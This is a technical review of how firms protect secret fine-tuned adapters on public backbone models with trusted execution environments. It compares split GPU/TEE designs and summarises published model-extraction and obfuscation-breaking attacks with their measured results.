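# Keeping Fine-Tuned Adapters Secret on a Public Backbone Model

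## Adapters, public backbones and what an attacker can see

An adapter is a small set of trained numbers that changes what a large, ready-made AI model, called the backbone, does. Anyone can download a capable backbone, and a firm that wants a model for its own work, such as reading medical images or handling hotel bookings, commonly takes one and trains an adapter for it on private data. Nearly all of the firm's finished model is therefore already public. Some engineers conclude that they only need to protect the adapter, so they keep it secret and leave the backbone public. How well this works depends on what an attacker can see without access to the adapter, and on what the attacker wants.

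### Backbone and delta

A neural network turns an input into an answer by passing it through a series of layers, with simple non-linear steps in between. Each layer multiplies its input by large tables of numbers, called weights, which are set by training. Pretraining is the first and largest round of training and uses a broad body of general data. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples for one task.

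Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, so the difference between the old and new weights contains as many numbers as the model itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues pointed out in *LoRA* (2021) that for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, this meant a new 350-gigabyte file for every task.

The alternative is to freeze the backbone's weights and train only what the developer has added. The simplest addition is a task head, a final layer that turns the backbone's features into answers for one task. If a backbone condenses a photograph into 1,000 features and the task has ten possible answers, the head is a table of 10,000 weights. Adapters are added deeper in the network. Some are small layers placed between the backbone's layers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the kind most relevant here, runs alongside the existing layers instead.

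Take one weight matrix of the backbone, W₀, with d rows and k columns. LoRA replaces it by

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the change. The number r, the rank, is small. When an input x arrives, A squeezes its k numbers down to r, B spreads those r numbers back over d outputs, and the network adds the result to what the backbone would have produced anyway. Hu and colleagues start B at zero, so that at first the adapter contributes nothing, and then train only A and B.

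The saving comes from the shape of the two matrices. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) counts r(d + k) numbers in the adapter, against d × k in the full matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter has 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 numbers against about 16.8 million, or 0.78%. The share of the whole model can be far smaller, since a developer need not adapt every matrix. Hu and colleagues cut the GPT-3 file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and adapting only two kinds of matrix. Performance seems to suffer little. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, an adapter of 4.7 million numbers on a backbone of 1.5 billion averaged 91.3, and full fine-tuning averaged 91.1.

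The delta is everything that customization adds to the backbone or changes in it, whether an adapter, a task head or plain weight differences. Anyone who holds both the tuned and the original weights can compute it by subtraction. *PHLoRA* (Vasani, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2025) did this with fully fine-tuned versions of Amazon's Nova models, then compressed the difference into LoRA form without access to the training data. In a test of Nova Pro on questions about financial documents, a rank-32 adapter kept only 42% of the delta's squared size. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 88.0%, and a stricter exact-match score fell from 62.5% to 55.2%.

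That result matters for secrecy in two ways. First, developers like to merge a finished adapter into the backbone, storing W in place of W₀, B and A, because the merged model runs no slower than the original. If the merged model is left unprotected, anyone with a copy of the backbone can recover the adapter. Second, an approximate delta may work quite well for a thief.

### Hardware that its owner cannot read

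Encryption protects a file on a disk or in transit, but a processor ordinarily needs the weights in plain form to run a model, and whoever controls the machine can then read them from memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines a TEE by three assurances: outsiders cannot view the data in use inside it, alter that data, or alter the code that runs there. Outsiders include the operating system, the administrators, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone else with physical access to the hardware, so a phone with a TEE can keep a secret from its own owner.

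The consortium acknowledges limits to this protection, which aims to make reading the data uneconomic for most attackers, though not impossible for all. A TEE is not expected to resist long invasive attacks on the chip, such as those using an electron microscope. The protection also assumes that there is no usable side channel, which is a physical trace of the computation that an attacker can measure from outside. For example, if a chip performs one operation for every 0 in a secret key and two for every 1, an attacker can work out the key from a record of the chip's power use.

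Before sending the decryption key to a remote machine, an adapter's owner must decide whether it is a genuine TEE running the right program. Remote attestation is the procedure for checking this. *RFC 9334*, an architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues from the internet's main standards body, divides the procedure into roles. The machine produces evidence for a verifier, typically measurements of the software it has loaded, signed by a component that the verifier has grounds to trust. The verifier compares the evidence with the values it expects, and the party with something at stake, here the adapter's owner, acts on the result. In a similar example from the document, a manufacturer releases a machine-learning model to a customer's device, or releases the key to an encrypted model already on it, only after the device has passed attestation. The document lists the customer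 among the possible attackers.

What a pass proves is fairly narrow. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built a service around Intel's TEE for cloud servers, and their adapter owner checks four things before letting go of the key:

- The hardware's signature is valid.
- The platform's reported state is acceptable.
- The measurements match an approved software image.
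- The evidence belongs to this very connection, so that nobody can replay an old answer or pass along another machine's.

In a test, a modified program reported the approved program's name, but its measurements revealed the change and the owner kept the key.

People must still decide how strict the attestation policy should be. The cloud platform used in the experiments reported its security status as out of date. The strict policy rejected it, and the experiments ran under a looser policy that accepted it. Attestation also does not limit what the approved program's answers reveal to the people who receive them.

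### On the device or on a server

A secret delta can be kept in either of two places. The first is the user's own device, such as a phone or computer. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) describes a design in which the device's graphics processor (GPU) runs most of the public backbone and a TEE on the same device runs the private portions. The work is split for speed, because running an entire network inside a TEE can take up to fifty times as long as normal, according to the paper.

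The other place to keep the delta is a server. If the provider owns the server, customers have no physical access to the machine that holds the delta. If the provider rents the server, the cloud company could steal the delta, but a TEE can prevent the company from reading it. Microsoft offers TEEs in its Azure cloud. Li and colleagues built a server-based service in which one party supplies the adapter, a second supplies the computer and a third sends the questions.

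Security researchers classify attackers by what they can observe. An attacker with white-box access can read a model's weights and the intermediate values it computes, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs. A customized model on a public backbone falls between these categories, because the attacker has white-box access to the vast majority of the weights but, if the adapter's protection works, only black-box access to the complete model.

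An attacker who knows which backbone the victim used has the same view of the public weights in every setting. Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker can work out the architecture from public information. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) notes, from earlier work, that an attacker can often copy a model without knowing its architecture, but that knowing it makes the copy more faithful. A public backbone supplies both the architecture and most of the trained weights.

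Split designs carry a unique risk because the backbone on the GPU and the adapter in the TEE must exchange intermediate results many times for each input, and the device's owner can watch this traffic. If the traffic were unprotected, the owner would see the inputs and outputs of each secret module. A LoRA module only multiplies its input by its weights, so the owner could solve for the weights with enough input-output pairs.

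Zhang and colleagues therefore mask the traffic. Before the TEE sends a list of values h to the GPU, it adds a list of random numbers m. The GPU applies its public layer g to the sum and returns g(h + m). Because g is linear, the TEE can subtract g(m), which it or the provider has computed beforehand, to get g(h). The GPU thus does the heavy multiplication without receiving h itself. The arithmetic uses rounded values modulo a large prime, which is why the mask hides h completely. The private modules and the non-linear steps stay inside the TEE. In the all-in-one design of Li and colleagues, both backbone and adapter run inside the TEE, so this internal traffic is not exposed and the operator sees only encrypted messages.

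The outputs remain visible, because the product is useless if nobody can read them. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) ranks outputs by how much they disclose. From least to most, they are a bare label ("cat"), the label with a confidence score, the scores of the few most likely labels, the scores of all labels, and the logits, which are the raw numbers from which the model computes its probabilities. More detailed outputs generally make an attack more effective. Zhang and colleagues assume label-only output and checked this assumption against 24 Android apps across eight common tasks. Every app returned just the label. A chatbot is harder to place on this scale, because it may withhold all its probabilities and still return several hundred words, each chosen by the tuned model.

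| Attacker | Backbone weights | Values at the boundary | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of a device with a TEE | Open to reading | Visible, but masked in the design of Zhang and colleagues | Labels only in that design |
| Customer of a remote server | Open to download, once the customer knows which backbone it is | None | Labels, scores or text, as the provider chooses |
| Operator of a rented server with a TEE | Open to reading | Encrypted traffic only in the design of Li and colleagues | None in that design, unless the operator also signs up as a customer |

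The last row shows that the operator sees less than a paying customer, even though the operator physically controls the machine. This is because the answers leave the TEE encrypted so that only the customer can read them.

### What counts as stealing the model

Success for an attacker with one of these views could mean at least three different things, and much disagreement about secret deltas arises because writers define success differently.

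The attacker might aim to obtain the weights. Jagielski and colleagues point out that queries alone can never determine a typical network's weights exactly, because doubling everything going into a neuron and halving everything coming out leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The realistic goal is functional equivalence, a copy that gives the victim's answer on every possible input. LoRA adds a similar ambiguity, since many different pairs B and A have the same product, but the attacker needs only the product because only it affects the model's behaviour. The argument about neurons also assumes that every weight is unknown. A frozen public backbone already fixes the order and scale of the neurons, which should remove most of the ambiguity there and leave the attacker much less to find.

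An attacker with a less strict goal might only try to match the victim's outputs on the inputs that matter. Fidelity measures how often the copy, or substitute model, gives the same output as the victim, whether or not that output is correct. For classifiers, this means counting matching labels. Text needs a different measure of similarity, because two replies can mean the same thing but have few words in common.

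Perfect fidelity is hard to reach by training alone. Jagielski and colleagues gave a hypothetical attacker the entire training set and training recipe of a network that classifies small pictures of clothing. The attacker's copies still agreed with the victim on only about 93.4% of test images, because of randomness in training. Those copies started from random weights, however. A substitute that starts from the victim's own backbone has much less to learn, so its agreement with the victim could be higher.

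Or the attacker might care only about usefulness and want a model that does the task as well as the victim does. Usefulness is measured against the correct answers, so a more useful model can have lower fidelity. Say the victim gets 90 of 100 test questions right. A copy that agrees with it on all 100 has perfect fidelity and also scores 90. A rival that scores 95 is more useful, but it must disagree with the victim on at least five questions and may disagree on as many as 15. A firm that wants to undercut the victim's prices would prefer the rival. Someone who wants to rehearse an attack on the victim, by searching for inputs that fool it, would prefer the copy because it makes the same errors.

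An attacker who achieves functional equivalence also achieves the other two kinds of success, but the reverse is not guaranteed. An attacker can have a model that does the victim's job without learning any of its secret weights. Zhang and colleagues designed their lock to reduce white-box access to black-box access with label-only output, and they do not claim to stop what leaks through the labels. Li and colleagues exclude copying through legitimate outputs from their threat model. Both designs aim to stop attackers from reading the weights. When the attacker already holds the backbone, it is an open question which of three things a secret delta protects: the weights, the behaviour or the usefulness.

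## The case for sealing only the delta

Sealing a whole customized model means running all of it inside a TEE. This would hide both the backbone and the delta, but it would be slow. The TEEs in ordinary phones and computers are part of the main processor, and neural networks need a GPU to do their multiplications quickly. Zhang and colleagues measured the difference on a desktop computer with SGX, an Intel TEE that shields part of a single program. A real-time service needs to process about 30 images a second. ResNet18, a small image classifier, processed 7.67 images a second inside the TEE and 288.56 on an unprotected GPU, while the larger VGG16 processed 1.55 and 103.10.

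Other ways to hide a whole model are expensive or even slower. Some recent GPUs have their own TEE. In *TEESlice*, the journal version of the same work, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) priced one of these, Nvidia's H100, at about $30,000 in June 2024, compared with less than $2,000 for a consumer RTX 4090. Cryptographic schemes can compute on data that stays encrypted throughout. In *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models*, Cai, An and colleagues (2025) timed two of these schemes on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. One took at least 35 minutes per request and the other at least 93 minutes, while a plain GPU took about five seconds.

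Fast, protected computation is scarce, and supporters of sealing only the delta argue that running a public backbone inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) wastes it, because anyone can download those weights. Ordinary software already uses TEEs selectively, keeping cryptographic keys inside and running the rest of its code outside.

Cai and colleagues add a commercial argument. If a bank or law firm lets a service train its know-how into a shared model, it cannot take that know-how back, because training spreads it across weights that serve everyone. An adapter in its own TEE stays separate, so its owner can license it to one client, set an expiry date and later have it erased without changing the backbone.

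Both arguments require the sealed part to contain all the private learning, but in most systems researchers had built by 2023, some of it was outside that part.

### Splitting after training

Those earlier systems also divided a network between a TEE and a GPU. Their designers first fine-tuned the whole model on private data, then decided which parts seemed sensitive enough to seal. Zhang and colleagues grouped the designs into five types and attacked one example of each, using three image classifiers and four image datasets.

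Their attacker first identifies the victim's architecture and downloads a matching public model. It then overwrites the public weights with whatever tuned weights the GPU exposes. Finally, it sends images to the victim and trains the resulting model on the victim's answers. For comparison, a black-box attacker has the public model and the answers but no tuned weights, because the victim runs entirely inside the TEE.

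| What the TEE held | System tested | Accuracy of the stolen copy, relative to the black-box attacker's copy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20% of the layers | SOTER | 3.76× |
| The largest 1% of the weights | Magnitude | 3.91× |
| The final classification layer | DarkneTZ | 3.92× |
| The first four layers | Serdab | 4.03× |
| The non-linear steps, with the weights outside scrambled | ShadowNet | 4.28× |
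| Nothing | Unprotected model | 4.28× |

Zhang and colleagues summarize the damage as 3.76 to 3.92 times the baseline, excluding the two worst performers. ShadowNet did no better than no protection, because the attacker used the public model to unscramble 95% of the hidden weights.

In raw accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in a hundred categories, the unprotected ResNet18 model got 81.63% of test images right, while the black-box attacker's copy got 15.41%. Against DarkneTZ, which seals the final layer, the attacker's copy reached 70.11%, only about 11.5 points below the unprotected model.

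The exposed weights also leaked information about the training data. In membership inference, an attacker guesses whether a particular example was in the private training set. These guesses were right 58% to 70% of the time on average against the earlier splits, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Sealing more of the model can hold a thief to the black-box level, but it leaves little speed to gain. Zhang and colleagues tested the four designs that have an adjustable boundary and found that the TEE had to run between 82% and 95% of the model's arithmetic on average to reach that level. They also could not find a rule for setting the boundary. When they sealed one small classifier backwards from the output, the TEE had to run 39% of the arithmetic with one set of images and all of it with another. A developer would therefore have to attack each new model to learn how much to seal.

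They attribute the leak to fine-tuning the whole network before choosing which layers to seal. This changes weights throughout the network, so every layer left on the GPU contains some of what the model learned from private data.

### Splitting before training

TEESlice, the masked-traffic design from Zhang and colleagues, reverses the order. The developer freezes a public backbone and attaches small private modules, called slices, which carry values from one backbone layer to a later one. The developer uses private data to train only the slices, each one-eighteenth the size of the backbone layer it feeds. The developer starts with many slices and learns an importance score for each during training, then removes the least important few, retrains, and repeats as long as accuracy stays within 1% of an ordinary fine-tuned model's.

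A thief can still read the backbone weights on the GPU, but those weights were never trained on the private data, and the thief could download them anyway. This is the strongest part of the case because it doesn't depend on judging which tuned weights are sensitive.

The attack results mostly support sealing only the delta. Membership inference fell to 50%, the level of random guessing. The stolen copies scored 1.23 times the black-box baseline on average, though the ratio varied widely. With VGG16 as the victim and ten image categories, the stolen copy scored 30.87% against a baseline of 14.62%. With ResNet18 and a hundred categories, it scored 10.90% against a baseline of 15.41%. Some of this variation may arise because TEESlice always used ResNet18 as the backbone, while the baseline attacker used a public model matching each victim.

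A further test let the attacker send between 50 and 30,000 queries and found no significant difference between TEESlice and full sealing (p = 0.81). This doesn't prove the two are equal, but it is consistent with the argument that the exposed weights give the attacker nothing extra. The journal version repeated the main experiment with five classifiers, and earlier splits scored 3.85 to 4.56 times the baseline, compared with 1.32 times for TEESlice.

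These results hold under particular assumptions. Two are already familiar: the model returns only a label, and the attacker can work out its architecture or an equivalent one. The threat model of Zhang and colleagues adds three more:

- Attacker and defender can both use public models and data.
- The attacker's queries number less than 1% of the training data.
- The TEE itself holds, with side channels out of scope. The journal version also excludes physical attacks on the chip.

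For CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images, the query limit allows fewer than 500 queries, although Zhang and colleagues note that black-box theft usually takes tens of thousands. Only the extra test used that many, and it compared TEESlice with full sealing. It therefore supports the claim that the exposed backbone adds no further risk, but it doesn't show how much an attacker who can make many queries could copy from either system.

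The protection's drawbacks were modest. The TEE did 4.95% of the arithmetic on average, and the average relative accuracy loss was 0.34%, excluding one victim model that was weaker than the backbone to begin with. The protected models processed 41 to 86 images a second, on average 18 times as many as a fully sealed model. The GPU accounted for only 2.84% of the running time. Nearly all the rest was spent on the slices, the non-linear steps and moving data between the GPU and the TEE.

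### The evidence on language models

Much of the current interest in adapters comes from language models, where the evidence is thinner. The 2023 paper tested BART, a language model of moderate size, on three tasks with two possible answers each. The stolen copies averaged 55.49% under TEESlice, 56.05% when the TEE held everything and 81.46% when it held nothing, which fits the image results. But on one task, judging whether a film review is favourable, the stolen copies scored 50.92% under both kinds of protection, which is about chance. Because the attacker learned nothing in either case, this task is a poor test of whether one protects better than the other.

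The journal version adds a way to use LoRA adapters as the slices. Importance scores are hard to train on large models, so the developer ranks adapters by the total size of their weights instead. In the section on large language models, however, Li and colleagues tested this method on vision transformers, which classify images but share much of their internal design with language models. The adapters needed 0.089% of the model's arithmetic, and accuracy fell by 0.235% in relative terms. The experiment did not include a stealing attack.

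The journal version shows that sealing LoRA adapters takes very little computation, and it argues, as before, that they are safe because the GPU holds only public weights. That reasoning applies quite well to language models, but the label-only assumption does not, and neither TEESlice paper tests a model that answers in free text.

### One token through one layer

Arithmetic is also a poor guide to speed when two processors must keep talking to each other. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. Every layer of a typical model first runs attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward step, which processes the token by itself. Attention uses four weight matrices (query, key, value and output) and the feed-forward step commonly uses two. Suppose all six have LoRA adapters,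 with the backbone on the GPU and the adapters in the TEE, as in the system that Cai and colleagues built. One token then passes through the layer like this:

1. The GPU multiplies the token's list x by the query, key and value matrices. Meanwhile it sends x to the TEE, which is the first crossing.
2. The TEE computes BAx for each of the three adapters and returns three corrections, the second crossing. The GPU adds them to its own results.
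3. The GPU runs attention and gets a new list, which it multiplies by the output matrix. It sends this list to the TEE and receives a correction, for crossings three and four.
4. The first feed-forward matrix takes crossings five and six. The GPU applies a non-linear step, and the second matrix takes crossings seven and eight.

The query, key and value adapters can share a message because they have the same input. The others have to wait because each one's input depends on an earlier correction. This arrangement therefore needs at least eight crossings per layer, while sending a separate message for every adapter would take twelve. With 32 layers, the minimum is 256 crossings per token, or 51,200 for a 200-token reply.

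Each message is small, so most of the time it takes is the fixed delay of crossing between the TEE and the GPU. Cai and colleagues timed three versions of their system on a question-answering task. Running everything in the TEE took 83.8 seconds per request. Moving the backbone to the GPU but sending a separate message for each adapter took 124.2 seconds, longer than not splitting the work at all. The finished system, which groups messages and balances work between the processors, took 10.4 seconds. Their headline claim of an 8.1 to 11.9 times speedup comes from comparing it with the other two versions.

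Cai and colleagues pruned 61% to 80% of the adapter weights with little loss of accuracy. This left roughly two of the six adapters in each layer, and so about four crossings, and made requests 1.7 to 2.4 times faster.

In TEESlice, by contrast, the TEE keeps the token's values and sends the GPU masked copies to multiply, so the number of crossings depends on the backbone's matrices. The same layer would need at least eight crossings even if pruning had removed every adapter in it. In return, the GPU never receives the unmasked values. In Cai and colleagues' system, the GPU computes x and adds the correction itself, so whoever runs the GPU sees the unmasked input-output pairs that could reveal an adapter's weights.

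TEESlice also has difficulty with attention. The TEE can prepare the unmasking in advance only when the GPU multiplies by fixed weights, but attention multiplies two lists that both depend on the user's input. To remove the masks, the TEE would have to do two more multiplications, each as large as the one it was meant to hand over. In the journal version, Li and colleagues propose replacing some attention steps with simpler ones that use only fixed weights. They acknowledge that replacing all of them would badly hurt performance, and they give no separate results for replacing only some.

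### What later systems seal

Three systems from 2025 apply the idea to larger models, and they disagree about what belongs in the TEE.

PKUS, the system of Cai and colleagues, stays closest to the original principle. It seals every adapter that survives pruning and leaves only the public backbone outside. It runs on a server, where several firms can each keep an adapter in a separate TEE and a single request can use all of them. On all three tasks, its accuracy stayed within one point of the better of full fine-tuning and ordinary LoRA. Cai and colleagues argue for its security by comparing it with cryptographic schemes. They ran no stealing attack, which is a serious gap given what this design exposes to the GPU.

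*AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that sealing every adapter on a user's device caused too much traffic, and it proposes sealing only the sensitive ones. The method injects random noise during training and uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, to rank adapters by their effect on model stealing. The sensitive adapters go into the TEE in compressed form, and the rest run on the GPU. The thief's copy reached about 39% accuracy, the same as when the TEE held everything.

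That is a good result against the attacks tested, but AegisGuard weakens the argument that made TEESlice so strong, because its adapters on the GPU have learned from private data. Their safety depends on the ranking being right, even against attacks that nobody tried when creating it. DarkneTZ and Magnitude also relied on a judgment about which weights mattered, and a better-informed attacker proved both wrong.

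By contrast, *SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) seals the adapters together with the query, key and value matrices and the feed-forward matrices. It argues that language models spread sensitive information across all their layers, and it aims to protect the entire deployed model. That makes sense for a proprietary model. With a frozen public backbone, it runs protected computation on weights that anyone can download, although it does hide more of the values passing through them.

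Their security test also provides little evidence about sealing. The attacker copied the model using only its answers, and the defence both sealed the weights and randomly altered the answers. The copy's word-for-word agreement with the original model then fell to 56.4%. Sealing the weights does not change the answers an attacker sees, so the random alterations are the likelier cause of any drop.

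| System | In the TEE | Stealing test | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEESlice (Zhang and colleagues) | All private slices and the non-linear steps | Copies at 1.23 times the black-box baseline | 18 times faster than full sealing on average; 1.4 to 12 times slower than a bare GPU |
| PKUS | All adapters left after pruning | None | About 6 and 10 times faster than full sealing on two models; 1.7 and 1.6 times slower than a bare GPU |
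| AegisGuard | The adapters ranked most sensitive | Copies at about 39% accuracy, level with full sealing | 2 to 3 times faster than earlier split designs |
| SecureInfer | Adapters and most of the backbone's matrices | Copying through answers that the defence had altered | 4.7 times faster than full sealing; 2.06 times slower than a bare GPU |

The speeds can't be used to rank the systems because they come from different hardware and very different models. SecureInfer's figures, for instance, come from a version of LLaMA-2 with only four layers. The four systems are also not fully independent evidence, since PKUS shares three authors with TEESlice, and Ziqi Zhang, the 2023 paper's lead author, worked on both AegisGuard and SecureInfer.

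### Black-box access is the promise

Even if the seal is perfect, an attacker can still query the model as a black box, so Zhang and colleagues regard defences against copying the model from its answers as separate measures that developers can add.

They expect black-box access to be a real obstacle because the attacker lacks information about the model's architecture and weights. A public backbone supplies most of that information, which greatly weakens this reasoning. Their own black-box attacker started from a public model and still did badly in the main tests, but it had only labels and very few queries. Whether sealing the delta is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how much an attacker could recover with more detailed outputs or more queries.

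A TEE can at least help limit the queries. In PKUS, the adapter's owner can set a maximum number of requests in each client's permission, and the code inside the TEE enforces the limit even against the server's operator. But a limit low enough to stop a thief could also be too low for an honest customer who uses the model every day.

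## Two views that a secret delta is not enough

A TEE can keep a delta's weights secret, but customers still see the outputs it helps produce. Some critics think those outputs are enough to copy what the delta does. Others think the backbone is often the expensive part of the product, so a design that leaves it public protects the wrong asset. Sealing the backbone as well would address the second objection, but it would not prevent copying through outputs.

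### Copying the behaviour without the weights

An attacker who signs up as a customer can train a copy of the model on the model's answers, which Jagielski and colleagues call a learning-based attack. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes copying everything a language model can do from copying one narrow behaviour with tailored prompts. A delta usually adds one narrow behaviour, so it should be easier to copy than everything the model can do.

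A public backbone gives the attacker a head start. In the GPT-3 example from Hu and colleagues, the adapter was one ten-thousandth the size of the model, so an attacker who downloads the backbone already has 99.99% of the finished model by size. Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) argue in *StolenLoRA* that a public backbone makes LoRA models easier to copy, since the attacker can freeze the backbone and train only a small adapter.

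The backbone's knowledge probably matters more than the number of missing weights. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied a model that its owner had tuned from BERT, a public language model, to answer questions about a passage. They used no real questions. Instead, they jumbled words from Wikipedia passages to make up questions, and trained their own download of BERT on the tuned model's answers. The copy scored 86.1 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, compared with 90.6 for the original, and the queries cost an estimated $115.

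They then repeated the attack using a small network with no pretrained language model. It scored 79.5 when the victim labelled real questions, but only 58.9 when the victim labelled the jumbled ones. BERT had already learned a good deal about language in pretraining, so the jumbled questions only had to convey the task. The small network had to learn both language and the task from them. In the BERT attack, the victim and the attacker both retrained the whole network, so the copy did not depend on having only a few weights to learn.

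The attacker may not need the victim's backbone. When Krishna and colleagues started the copy from XLNet, a stronger public model, it scored 89.2. They concluded that attackers should pick the most capable model available and that matching the victim's architecture matters less. If that holds generally, a firm gains little protection against copying by hiding which backbone it used, or by keeping the backbone itself secret along with the delta.

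This evidence has two limits. The attacker sent 87,599 queries, as many as the victim had training examples, while Zhang and colleagues assumed fewer than 1% of that number when they tested TEESlice. The copy also fell well short of functional equivalence, with agreement scores against the victim of 86.6 on real questions and 59.2 on new jumbled ones. However, Krishna and colleagues also trained five victims that differed only in their random starting point, and these scored 90.4 and 53.0 against each other. The copy therefore resembled the victim about as closely as a second training run by the owner would have.

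An attacker with its own examples of the task could tune the public backbone on them without using the victim's model, so neither a seal nor a query limit would apply.

Critics argue that a customer's access to a model may already be enough to copy it. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), which proposes a defence that works on a model's outputs, describes earlier attacks as showing that query access alone lets an attacker approximate a model or partly reconstruct it. Supporters of sealing never claimed to stop this, and training a copy does take more work than reading a file.

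### When the backbone is the valuable part

Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) conclude in *CoreGuard* that the owner must protect all the parameters. Someone who steals a task-specific model usually wants it because the task's training data is scarce, which is why researchers commonly assume the attacker has only about 1% of that data. But a capable language model is itself scarce, so it is worth stealing even for tasks with plentiful data. The thief can choose such a task, fine-tune the stolen model on it, and ignore the owner's task. *CoreGuard* calls this foundational capability stealing.

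The concern is greatest when a firm puts its own model on customers' devices. Li, Xie and colleagues give the example of Apple, which built a 3-billion-parameter language model into its phones' operating system. If Apple kept only the task adapters secret, a phone's owner could copy the rest of the model and build on it.

Their experiments simulated this theft with four language models and four tasks: mathematics, database queries, medical questions and reading comprehension. The attacker copied every exposed weight into a replica, then tuned it on the task's entire training set.

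| Protection | Medical questions, LLaMA3-8B | Mathematics, LLaMA3-8B | Average over all 16 tests, relative to full sealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 53.1% | 9.58× |
| TEESlice | 77.0% | 53.8% | 9.59× |
| DarkneTZ | 72.5% | 51.3% | 8.43× |
| ShadowNet | 10.0% | 4.2% | 1.09× |
| CoreGuard | 11.0% | 6.2% | 1.17× |
| Full sealing | 10.5% | 4.1% | 1.00× |

TEESlice did no better than leaving the model unprotected. This follows almost by definition, because TEESlice leaves the backbone readable by design and this attacker wanted only the backbone.

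The size of the gap is harder to interpret. Under full sealing, the attacker knew only the model's architecture, so its replica presumably started from untrained weights. The medical task has three possible answers, and a score of 10.5% suggests that the replica often failed to produce a valid one. A real attacker would instead download the best public model and tune it. The ratio of 9.6 therefore measures the value of having a pretrained backbone over having none. A company's loss is its backbone's advantage over the best free alternative, which these experiments don't measure.

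### Locking the backbone by shuffling it

To avoid running the whole model in a TEE, CoreGuard leaves the weights on the GPU in an unusable order. Take a layer that multiplies a list of features x by a matrix W. Before shipping the model, the provider shuffles the rows of W with a secret permutation π, and the device stores πᵀW. Ordinary input now meets the wrong rows and produces nonsense. Input shuffled in the matching order works perfectly:

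(xπ)(πᵀW) = xW

Shuffling the input before every layer would need constant traffic between the TEE and the GPU. CoreGuard avoids most of this traffic by also shuffling the columns of the layers that produce each block's output, so the output is already in the right order for the next block. The TEE shuffles the features once, halfway through the network, and the new order carries through every later layer. A fresh random mask stops the device's owner from comparing the features before and after the shuffle. For LLaMA3-8B, this takes 5 transfers, compared with 448 for ShadowNet, and accuracy stayed within half a point of the original on every task. However, Li, Xie and colleagues counted operations and data volumes rather than timing the system on a real device.

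Attackers who tried to learn the permutation by training a substitute for it did no better than the attacker facing full sealing. With 4,096 features, there are also far too many possible orders to guess. But an attacker who has a similar, unshuffled model can compare the two models instead of guessing. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found that when a victim model is tuned from a public one, shuffling and rescaling leave much of the resemblance between them intact. They used that resemblance to copy victims protected by several published locks, and the copies performed about as well as the victims. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) reports an attack on one such lock, ArrowCloak, that needs the public starting model but no queries or training data.

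ShadowNet failed completely in Zhang and colleagues' tests but later did almost as well as full sealing in the CoreGuard tests. Only the attacker in the earlier tests compared the scrambled weights with the public model, which probably explains the difference.

The CoreGuard appendix argues that recovering the permutation is as hard as learning with errors, a mathematical problem that some modern encryption relies on. This argument is weak when a closely related model is public, because matching the rows of two similar weight matrices is a standard assignment problem. The attack on ArrowCloak recovers the hidden order by solving this problem.

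Implementation choices can also defeat this type of lock. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes how an attacker could recover all the weights from a system like TransLinkGuard, an earlier lock by several of CoreGuard's designers, if the system built its masks from a fixed, precomputed set. CoreGuard specifies a different mask each time, so a product that reused masks to save time would lose part of the design's protection.

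### Moving part of the backbone into the adapter

Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, protect a proprietary backbone by removing a small but important part of it and returning that part only through authorized adapters. Their method relies on singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple patterns ranked from strongest to weakest. It works as follows:

1. The provider splits each selected weight matrix W into L, the sum of its few strongest patterns, and the remainder W̃. Most of the experiments remove four patterns. The device receives only W̃.
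2. The provider adds L to every adapter, so an adapter that used to contribute BA now contributes L + BA. This raises its rank by four.
3. The provider decomposes the combined adapter in the same way. Its four strongest patterns become restoration keys, which a TEE protects, and the rest goes on the device as an adapter of the original rank.
4. A random rotation of the stored adapter's two matrices removes an obvious trace of the procedure without changing their product.
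5. At run time, W̃, the stored adapter and the keys add up to exactly W + BA.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, L takes 32,768 numbers to store, or 0.2% as many as the full matrix. An authorized user can run the backbone with an adapter but never receives the original backbone by itself.

Without the keys, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced collapsed images, and GPT-2 repeated the same two characters. With the keys, both matched their original performance. Removing four patterns was not enough for the compact image generator Sana-0.6B, whose images still showed recognizable dogs and aeroplanes until Ahn and colleagues removed 16.

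An attacker can also try to repair the damaged backbone by training it. Ahn and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion, comparing LoREnc with NNSplitter, an older defence that alters selected weights. They trained for one pass over up to 100,000 examples and scored how well the resulting images matched their captions. The undamaged model scored 0.267.

| Training examples | LoREnc, 4 patterns removed | LoREnc, 64 patterns removed | NNSplitter |
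|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.118 | 0.132 | 0.187 |
| 100 | 0.137 | 0.125 | 0.240 |
| 1,000 | 0.159 | 0.135 | 0.267 |
| 10,000 | 0.211 | 0.169 | 0.267 |
| 100,000 | 0.231 | 0.187 | 0.251 |

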